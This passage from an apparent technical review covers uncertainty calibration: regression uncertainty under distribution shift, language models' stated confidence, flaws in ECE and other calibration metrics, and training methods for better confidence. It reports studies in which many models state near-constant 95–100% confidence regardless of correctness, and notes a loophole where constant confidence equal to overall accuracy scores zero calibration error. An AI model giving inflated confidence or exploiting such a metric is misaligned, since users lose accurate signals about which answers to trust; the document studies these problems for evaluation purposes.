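On held-out data near the training set, the total predicted uncertainty is only 4% too small. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a single factor corrects this, but far from the training data it raises the uncertainty only from 1.41 to 1.47, less than half of what it should be. Even detecting the 4% error would take about 2,600 held-out cases, because noise obscures most of it.

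JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, fits two numbers for an ensemble of classifiers. One makes each member's probabilities more or less extreme, and the other scales the disagreement between members. In the table's example, a comparable correction would multiply the spread by 3 and leave the noise unchanged, which would be correct both near the data and far from it. On text-classification tasks, JUCAL improved the log score by up to 15% over existing calibration methods. But it still fits both numbers on held-out data, and it assumes that disagreement is wrong by the same factor everywhere. No such factor could correct the carbon ensembles, because their disagreement fell as their errors grew.

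To measure how much coverage can fall, Chen and Ferson divided standard datasets by distance from the training data and tested methods including a single network that predicts its own noise level. On a power-plant dataset, this network's intervals covered all the values inside the training range but only 73% beyond it. On a ship-propulsion dataset, coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The network does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so its coverage was likely to fall.

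The paper's own method widens its prediction intervals with distance from the training data. The intervals covered practically 100% of the values on all eight datasets, both near the training data and far from it, but this coverage overstates the method's quality because the intervals can be extremely wide. On the power-plant data, even for inputs close to the training data, the average interval was 65 times as wide as the range that contains the middle 90% of all outcomes, so it ruled out almost nothing.

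### What a tester can check

A tester who can obtain true values for unusual inputs should plot the actual error and the predicted uncertainty against the size of the shift, on the same axes. Kurniawan and colleagues did this for each lattice spacing. Such a plot makes it easy to see where the two curves separate, which a single average over all the shifted cases could have hidden. With enough cases, the tester can also bin them by distance and compute the coverage or the mean squared z-score in each bin, as in any test of adaptivity. Detecting a fall in coverage from 95% to 89%, like the one in the fusion study, takes about 120 independent cases in a bin. Successive moments of one experiment count for less than independent cases because their errors are similar.

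The choice of distance needs its own check. Lysogorskiy and colleagues tried one set of features that failed to flag stretching in any of six elements. As the atoms moved apart, their features shrank towards zero, which lay well inside the range of the training data, so the most extreme cases resembled the training data. Where possible, it is safer to order the cases by a physical quantity, such as the spacing of the atoms, and to vary one such quantity at a time, since errors may grow in one direction but not in another.

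If no true values exist beyond the training data, the tester can create a shift by holding out a region of the existing data. For example, the tester could remove the most compressed crystals from the training set, retrain the model and test it on them. Removing a middle range instead tests the model in the gap between two clusters. Random splits test neither case, because they leave similar examples in both the training and test sets.

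Passing such a test shows only that the model's uncertainties behave well at the distance tested. The carbon ensembles' uncertainties rose at first, so a held-out region just outside the training data might have made them look trustworthy. The tests need to include inputs as far from the training data as those the model will be used on.

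## Language models that report nearly the same confidence for every answer

Many language models, when prompted for their confidence, output 95% or 100% for almost every answer, right or wrong. This is similar to a regression model that predicts the same uncertainty for every input, except that other measures of the language model's confidence may still vary.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

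The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for a number, usually from 0 to 100, with the answer or just after it. This works with any model, including those available only as an online service.

Confidence can also be taken from token probabilities. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single label, such as B in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that label can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, a tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) notes that some commercial services do not return token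 probabilities.

The tester can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If 12 of 16 answers mean the same thing, that answer gets a confidence of 0.75. This takes much more computation, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that the repeated answers all agreed for four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of another's eight.

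The choice of method can matter a great deal. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared all three on 1,500 short factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.559 | 0.778 |
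| Probability of "true" | 0.596 | 0.700 |
| Agreement among 16 samples | 0.825 | 0.251 |

Agreement among samples sometimes performs worse than the model's stated confidence. When Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, agreement among four samples had an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.661 for stated confidence. Four samples allow only a few different confidence values, so agreement can be as coarse as stated confidence.

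### Expected calibration error and the constant answer

The usual measure of calibration for language models is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues give a small example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only ones where it put its own chance of success at 50% or more, and state a probability for each. They later excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model settled 9 of the other 87.

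| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share settled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 points |

Weighting each gap by the number of conjectures in its bin gives an ECE of 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its mean stated probability (61.7%) minus its success rate (10.3%), apart from rounding.

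If the model had stated 10.3% for all 87 conjectures, they would all fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE would be zero. But the numbers would no longer help a mathematician choose what to work on. The actual numbers did help, because the model settled 24% of the conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and only 7% of the rest.

Matta and colleagues make the same argument about the calibration error reported alongside accuracy on benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. This version of the error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares over the bins and takes the square root, but a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer still scores exactly zero. A low calibration error on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the model's confidence is higher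 for right answers than for wrong ones.

This loophole requires the stated confidence to match the model's accuracy on the benchmark, and most models with nearly constant confidence state a number that is far too high. Constant confidence also makes published figures hard to compare, because a model that always states the same confidence c has an ECE of |c − accuracy|. If it always states 95%, its ECE is 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.65 where it gets 30% right. If a newer version answers more questions correctly on a hard benchmark, its ECE falls even if its stated confidence stays the same.

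Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found this kind of pattern in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, or better.

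Matta and colleagues also argue that confidence can be calibrated over a whole benchmark but badly wrong on part of it. This argument is weaker because they use the wrong answers as their example of such a part, and a user doesn't yet know which answers are wrong. QUMPHY's comparison of recordings with and without the heart condition has the same problem. Grouping by topic, which Matta and colleagues also mention, avoids it.

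The next table returns to the model that answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, with equal numbers of each.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for easy, 50% for hard (correct) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 70% for every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% for every question | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 99% for easy, 98% for hard | 0.285 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

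The Brier score and AUROC can distinguish the first two rows, but ECE cannot. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also favors the Brier score here. Its main criticism is that developers rarely publish any such measure. None of the nine recent model reports it covers, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a calibration result.

### How little the stated numbers vary

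*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage. Cacioli registered predictions before collecting the data. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, and the share was above 87% for six of the seven models. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%.

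*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that already runs on consumers' devices and found its confidence even closer to constant. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. Its ECE of 0.70 was the highest of the small models compared, though the paper notes that this is partly a result of nearly every confidence being 99%.

Larger models also report few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The confidence scale had 101 values, but each model used only 15 to 28 of them, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% and was right on 79% of those.

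Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's stated confidence follows its own token probabilities. For 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, they compared the stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability of the chosen option on eight classification tasks. The correlation within each combination of task, model and prompt averaged only 0.135.

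The correlation between stated confidence and token probability is low partly because neither varies much. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, often give their chosen option a probability close to 1 and state a confidence near the top of the scale. A low correlation doesn't prove that the stated confidence is the worse of the two, because token probabilities can themselves be wrong. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence depends on information that its token probabilities don't contain.

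Kumaran and colleagues found that the model forms a signal of its confidence as it finishes the answer, before it has to state it. When they copied the internal activity at the end of the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. A stated number can therefore reflect a real assessment of the answer, at least in this model.

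### Invalid, or only coarse?

Cacioli argues that confidence scores like those of the seven small models are invalid rather than miscalibrated. The argument is sound because recalibration can't separate answers that all received the same confidence, such as 95%.

However, the test behind the label is too strict. It reduces every confidence to "high" (50% or more) or "low". It labels a model invalid if more than 95% of its responses fall in one category, or if at least 95% of its wrong answers get a high confidence. All seven models failed. But a model that stated 99% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one would also fail, even though its confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

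The models' AUROC values ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so most of them ranked answers a little better than chance. Cacioli attributes the low values to the small number of responses below the top of the scale, and a calculation supports this explanation. Suppose 35% of the answers are wrong and all confidences of 95% or more are equal. If 3% of responses are below 95%, AUROC can't exceed 0.54, even if all of them are wrong. If 13% are below 95%, the limit is 0.69. A user could still act on those few low confidences, but would miss most of the errors.

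Dai and Wang report AUROC values of 0.74 to 0.88 for their six models and conclude that coarse confidence values can still rank answers well. At least two of these AUROC values conflict with their other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it stated a confidence of 100. About 65% of its wrong answers must have had a confidence of 100, so no right answer could rank above them. Even if every other wrong answer ranked below every right one, the model's AUROC would be at most 0.57, or 0.62 as an average over the three datasets, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.64 to 0.69, and they report 0.74.

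This limit doesn't apply to the values for the other four models, because their most common reported confidence is 90 or 95, and right answers can receive a higher one. But the study is not reliable evidence for the ranking until someone explains the discrepancy.

Models released in the second half of 2026 provide better evidence. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents used satellite images to answer 226 questions about changes in land use and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

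| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Answers at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 36.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
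| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

Most of these models' stated confidence clearly varies from answer to answer. Nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's answers had a stated confidence of 0.9 or above, and about one in 90 of those was wrong. The Claude models were, if anything, too cautious. When Opus 5.5's stated confidence was below 0.7, it was still right 79% of the time. Only Gemini 3 Flash kept the older pattern, with nine in ten answers at 0.9 or above.

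Some of the ranking reflects the type of question. Opus 5.5 was right on 94% of questions that required a computation, with a mean confidence of 0.71, and on 79% of those that required mapping, with a mean confidence of 0.63. A user who already knows which type is harder therefore learns less from the stated confidence than the AUROC suggests.

Other results from the same months are less favourable. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were correct. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave more varied confidences. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's AUROC on the open conjectures was 0.714, but with only nine successes, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

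In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

So "invalid" fairly describes the on-device model with an AUROC of 0.471, but not GPT-6.1 Terra. Confidence has to be checked for each model and kind of task, and a large share of answers tied at the most common value is a useful warning that it may not be usable.

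### Model size, questions and prompts

Model size probably explains some of the difference. On TriviaQA questions, Cacioli's small models reached an AUROC of 0.68 at best, while the two models that Meyer and colleagues tested reached 0.956 and 0.937. The comparison is rough because Meyer and colleagues used a different prompt and only 100 questions, of which the two models got nine and eight wrong. In the *EarthRecord* results, Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked its answers less well than the larger Claude models did.

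But size alone is not enough. The 30-billion-parameter model that Matta and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.559, while the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B reached 0.71 in the tests of Kumaran and colleagues and used both ends of its confidence scale. The two studies used different questions and prompts. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model for its confidence only after it had answered, and had it choose among classes such as "almost certain". Zhang and colleagues found that the link between stated confidence and token probabilities strengthened with size in models without instruction tuning, but stayed flat or weakened in instruction-tuned ones. No study here varied size alone over the full range.

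A high AUROC is also easier to reach when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions, just as the correlation between uncertainty and error can be higher when error sizes vary widely. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 on one benchmark may therefore be no better at judging its own answers than a model with 0.7 on another.

Prompts can change a model's stated confidence without adding information. Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities, and telling the model to report its internal probabilities didn't significantly help. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in the same answers, keeping its meaning, the stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8 for accepting an answer, 4% to 9% of the decisions changed. Karmakar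 and Chatterjee replaced a scale from 0 to 1 with percentages, and every model remained overconfident.

### Other scales and finer numbers

Since models tend to report round numbers, Dai and Wang tried scales with fewer of them. A scale from 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE than the usual 0 to 100 for all six models. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, the ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054.

Most of that gain seems to come from using bins of equal width. When Dai and Wang used bins with equal numbers of answers instead, the ECE was 0.051 on the old scale and 0.048 on the new one. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the new scale lowered the ECE from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-number bins. They also report that confidence separates right from wrong answers slightly better on the new scale, but this needs confirmation because of the problem with their AUROC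 values.

Other changes to the scale made the problem worse. With 60 as the lowest allowed value, the models' confidence ratings clustered even closer to the top. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the responses were multiples of five, although only about 20% of the available numbers are. Cacioli replaced the percentages with ten verbal classes, and five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The new prompt referred to "the answer above" before any answer had been given, so its wording, rather than the classes, may have caused the low accuracy.

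Merdjanovska and colleagues take a different approach and use the probabilities behind the digits. Suppose a model states 95%, but its first digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and its second had a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0. The averaged confidence is then

10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0) = 91.5%

For Qwen3-32B, this raised the number of distinct confidences per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. The ranking hardly improved (AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670), and ECE barely changed (from 0.235 to 0.234). The ranking should have improved more if the digits had contained much information for separating answers tied at 95%.

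Finer numbers give users more choice of where to set a cut-off. On film reviews, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the predictions using the stated numbers, compared with 28.1% using the averaged ones. This example favours the averaged numbers, because rejecting 23.6% by the stated numbers already gave 97.9% accuracy.

Confidence scores with only a few possible values can also mislead testers who plot accuracy against the share of rejected answers. If testers join the few points with straight lines, the curve includes cut-offs that don't exist. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods by the area under this curve when the points were joined with straight lines, but last when the curve was drawn in steps, which show only the available cut-offs.

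Zhang and colleagues show most directly that varied confidences are not necessarily well calibrated. Across their tests, stated confidences that were more widely spread correlated better with the token probabilities but differed from them more in size. Spread-out confidences can still be useful as weights, because weighting requires only that higher numbers go with better answers. When GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, a simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%.

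### Training models to state better confidences

The standard way to train reasoning models rewards only right answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a wrong answer then costs the same at 99% confidence as at 10%, so nothing discourages confident mistakes. The usual remedy adds a proper score to the reward. One common version is

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.90 at a confidence of 0.95 but only −0.25 at 0.5. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the best average confidence for a question under a strictly proper score is the model's success rate on it.

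Training may never reach that optimum. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell during training with this reward, but its AUROC did not rise. The model still used a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's explanation is that a model learns only from the confidences it happens to state during training. For each possible value, the training signal is

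(how often the model states the value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If the model outputs a confidence of 30% only once in a thousand attempts, that value gets almost no reinforcement, even when it would be the best choice. Moving the confidence for most answers from 95% to 80% is much easier to learn and is enough to lower the ECE.

The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a step before this training that shows the model examples from the whole confidence scale. The model writes 50 answers to each question, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result (1 or 0). If the success rate is 60%, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3, which average to 0.6 over all the attempts. The developers then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value. For wrong answers, the model is trained only on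 the confidence to state, so it doesn't learn to copy their reasoning. Adding this step improved calibration and ranking for five training methods over 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

An experiment on a smaller model shows why low-confidence training examples matter. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on confidences derived from how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The preregistered version kept only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After seeing this result, Cacioli repeated the training with the hard questions included, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same confidences shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement.

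The retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, so its confidences were too extreme in both directions, although relabelling the two groups as 22% and 77% would fix that. A confidence measure with only two values can therefore be far more informative than one with dozens. Retraining also lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the successful version still needs a replication planned in advance.

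It may also be possible to read the model's confidence from its internal activity without changing the model. A simple classifier, or probe, trained on the original Gemma model's activity reached an AUROC of 0.805 on the same trivia questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found that such probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts world events. Probes require access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, so developers and users of open models can use them, but someone who sees only the text cannot.

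## Which measures to rely on when they disagree

The measures described so far check different properties, so they can rank the same uncertainties in different orders. A developer can make many methods look good by choosing a favourable measure. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that the ranking of recalibration methods for image classifiers depended heavily on which calibration measure was used.

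### Rank correlation, miscalibration area and log score

Rasmussen and colleagues compared these three measures on chemical data. The miscalibration area is the area between a model's calibration curve and the diagonal, so its best value is zero. They drew the curve from the sizes of the z-scores and assumed normal errors.

Predicted uncertainties can have large faults even when the miscalibration area is near zero. In a simulation, Rasmussen and colleagues made the errors 25% too large for predictions with small uncertainties and 20% too small for those with large ones. Each group had a miscalibration area of 0.07, but the area for all the predictions together was close to zero because the two faults cancelled. Binning by predicted uncertainty reveals both faults. With one bin per group, the relative gaps between error and uncertainty are 0.25 and 0.20, so the ENCE is 0.225. The mean squared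 z-score is much less sensitive to them. If the groups are equally large, it is (1.25² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.10, which takes roughly 2,000 cases to distinguish reliably from 1.

The same cancellation occurred in seven of their nine random forests. These seven had miscalibration areas of at most 0.01, although their small uncertainties were too small and their large ones too large. Four of them failed the test on the variance of the z-scores, so even two measures of average calibration disagreed.

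The next table compares two pairs of uncertainties. The first pair is for the same predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in oil rather than water, with each uncertainty measuring distance from the training data in a different layer of a network. The second pair comes from two networks that predict the energy needed to remove an electron from a metal complex. The last column gives the slope of the binned errors against the binned uncertainties, which should be 1.

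| Uncertainties | Rank correlation | Miscalibration area | Log score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility, distance in the last layer | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| Solubility, distance in an earlier layer | 0.23 | 0.05 | −0.46 | 1.85 |
| Electron removal, evidential regression | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Electron removal, distance | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

In both pairs, the uncertainties with the better rank correlation are worse by every other measure. The earlier-layer distances ranked the molecules better, but the resulting uncertainties varied too little. When Rasmussen and colleagues converted the distances to uncertainties with a more flexible formula, the log score improved to −0.48 and the rank correlation stayed at 0.23. So recalibration could close about half of the gap in log score.

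### Thirteen measures on 26 datasets

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, made a much broader comparison. They trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real datasets, with 164 to 34,941 cases each, and on 10 artificial ones without noise, and ranked the datasets by each of 13 measures. Rankings were similar among the proper scores, and also among most of the measures that use bins or coverage levels. On the real data, the two groups' rankings were partly the reverse of each other.

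This is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems. The CRPS has the units of the predicted quantity, so a dataset with large values tends to have a large CRPS however good its uncertainties are. The root mean squared error doesn't use the uncertainties, yet it ranked the datasets much as the proper scores did.

Comparing the same model before and after recalibration is a fairer test. Wibbeke and colleagues tried four recalibration methods on the real datasets and counted only changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. They don't report how often pairs of measures conflicted overall, and some of the conflicts were probably due to chance. The smallest dataset left only about 49 cases for testing. With that few cases in ten bins, even correct uncertainties would have an ENCE of about 25%, so a 3% change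 means little. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

To find out which measures were right, they simulated predictions with correct uncertainties and then altered them in four ways:

- They multiplied every uncertainty by 0.9.
- They multiplied the uncertainties by factors ranging from 0.9 to 1.1.
- They multiplied every prediction by 0.9.
- They multiplied the predictions by factors rising from 0.9 to 1.1, and the uncertainties by factors falling from 1.1 to 0.9.

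A measure counted as detecting a change if its value worsened by at least 3%. The ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which combines the coverage and average width of intervals, detected changes most consistently. The CWC was the most stable over 100 repetitions of the last alteration. Wibbeke and colleagues still recommend the ENCE for general use, because it can reveal faults at particular levels of uncertainty and has no penalty setting to choose.

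The 3% rule favours measures whose best value is zero. Multiplying correct uncertainties by 0.9 raises the ENCE from near zero to about 0.11, but raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3%. A percentage change in the log score depends on the units, because switching from metres to millimetres adds 6.9 to every score. The same multiplication worsens the log score by 0.012 nats on average, which a case-by-case comparison could detect with about 1,500 cases. The mean squared z-score needs only about 400, so proper scores are less sensitive to this fault, partly because the fault does little harm.

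Multiplying every prediction by 0.9 isn't always harmful either. It shrinks the random errors by 10%, which lowers the expected squared error wherever the true value is within about 4.4 standard deviations of zero. Some proper scores improved after this change, and for some datasets the improvement may have reflected better predictions.

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared four measures and reached a different conclusion. It found the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues the most stable and the easiest to interpret. But random uncertainties can score perfectly on that measure, as the Cauchy example showed, so stability is not enough reason to rely on it. The paper also advises against rank correlation, but this advice rests on doubtful numbers. For one artificial dataset, it reports a rank correlation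 of 0.03 for the correct uncertainties, when the value should be about 0.54.

### Problems with the coverage width-based criterion

The CWC is the average interval width divided by the range of the outcomes. If coverage is below its target, the result is multiplied by

1 + exp(50 × (target − coverage))

For a 95% target, coverage of 94.9% roughly doubles the score, and coverage of 90% multiplies it by 13. Even correct intervals fall slightly below the target on about half of all test sets, so chance alone can double their score.

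A worse problem is that intervals of zero width have a CWC of zero, the best possible value. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a paper on wind power, adds a small constant to prevent this. The CWC is still not a proper score, as the easy and hard inputs show. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the easy inputs and 3 on the hard ones, and the first three sets of intervals in the table all cover 95% of the values overall.

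| Half-width for easy and hard inputs | CWC × range of outcomes | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 and 5.88 (correct) | 7.84 | 9.35 |
| 2.30 and 5.28 | 7.58 | 9.62 |
| 4.93 for both | 9.86 | 12.38 |
| 0 for both | 0 | 63.8 |

The interval score is a proper score for intervals. It adds the interval's width to a penalty for each miss. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearer end. Only the interval score ranks the correct intervals first. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) also describes it as better suited than the CWC to judging intervals. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that it suits intervals intended to miss equally often above and below.

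### How the number of bins changes the ENCE

The ENCE has its own weakness, which Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, demonstrates. It averages absolute gaps, so random gaps above and below zero don't cancel. In a bin of k normal errors, the root mean squared error typically differs from its true value by a share of about 1/√(πk). With M test cases in N equal bins, k is M/N, so correct uncertainties have

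ENCE ≈ √(N / (πM))

For 5,000 cases, this gives 2.5% with 10 bins, 4.8% with 36 and 8% with 100. For 500 cases and 10 bins, it also gives 8%. A developer could therefore lower the ENCE of well-calibrated uncertainties just by using fewer bins. When the uncertainties are badly wrong, the real gaps account for most of the ENCE, so the number of bins hardly affects it.

Pernot's solution is to compute the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot it against √N, fit a straight line and extend it back to √N = 0. The uncertainties pass if the 95% interval for the intercept contains zero. For the molecular energies of Busk and colleagues, the ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the intercept was only 1.9%. The interval is approximate because every point in the plot comes from the same errors. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises keeping at least 30 cases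 in each bin and leaving out the smallest numbers of bins, where the points often depart from the line.

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) shows that the choice of bins can also change the calibration error of stated confidences, even in very large samples, and proposes cumulative measures that need no bins.

### Heavy tails and confidence intervals

A few extreme values can dominate any average of squares. Pernot applied two tests of average calibration to nine published sets of chemical and materials predictions. One test compares the mean squared error with the mean squared uncertainty, and the other uses the mean squared z-score. The tests gave opposite results for five of the nine datasets. In a later collection of 33 materials datasets, they gave the same result for only 14. Some disagreement was likely in that collection because the developers had fitted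 the uncertainties in a way that pushes the mean squared z-score towards 1.

Pernot also simulated correct uncertainties, which a test with a 95% interval should pass 95% of the time. When the uncertainties had very heavy tails but the z-scores were normal, the comparison of averages passed them less than 80% of the time, while the z-score test stayed at 95%. When the z-scores themselves had very heavy tails, both rates fell to about 65%. The z-score test is therefore safer, but not always reliable.

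A tester can check for this problem by calculating

skewness = (mean − median) / mean distance from the median

for the squared errors, z-scores and uncertainties. Squared normal numbers give 0.64. Pernot distrusts the z-score test if the squared z-scores exceed 0.8. He distrusts the comparison of averages if the squared errors exceed 0.8 or the squared uncertainties exceed 0.6. Only six of the 33 materials datasets were within the limits for both errors and uncertainties. Binning by uncertainty doesn't remove heavy tails from the errors, so the ENCE has the same problem.

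Every measure needs a confidence interval, and the tester should publish the interval as well as the verdict. One of the 33 datasets had a huge mean squared z-score but passed the z-score test only because its interval was so wide. The rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.23 in the solubility example come from 5,000 molecules, so each has a standard error of about 0.014 and the difference is probably real. With 200 molecules, the standard errors would be about 0.07 and the difference could easily be due to chance. To compare two sets of uncertainties, the tester should use the same bootstrap resamples for both and calculate the difference for each resample.

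An interval is not enough to decide whether uncertainties pass or fail when the measure has no fixed target, as with the ENCE and rank correlation. A simulation can supply a target, but Pernot found that this target depends heavily on the assumed shape of the error distribution. He recommends simulating with both normal and heavier-tailed errors, and not using the measure as a pass-or-fail test if the two targets clearly differ.

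### One proper score or several checks

Using a single proper score avoids many of these conflicts, because the score depends on both whether the uncertainties are the right size and whether they vary correctly across inputs. A developer who chooses the score in advance also can't switch later to a measure that makes the results look better.

The log score's main drawback is that it also depends on accuracy and noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected score into the penalty that even a perfect forecast would receive and the extra penalty for the model's departure from that forecast. For the random forests of Rasmussen and colleagues, the log score improved from 1.42 to 1.11 when the training set grew from 1,000 to 150,000 molecules. If the reported uncertainties had been exactly right, the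 scores would have been 1.40 and 1.09. Both forests scored 0.02 worse than this, so the improvement came from smaller errors and not from better calibration. Comparing different uncertainties for the same predictions avoids this problem.

A proper score also doesn't identify the fault. For the easy and hard inputs, each of these models loses about 0.26 nats compared with the ideal forecast:

- The predictions are as good as possible, but the uncertainty is constant.
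- The predictions are as good as possible, but every uncertainty is about 35% too small.
- The uncertainties are right for every input, but the errors are 29% larger than they need to be.

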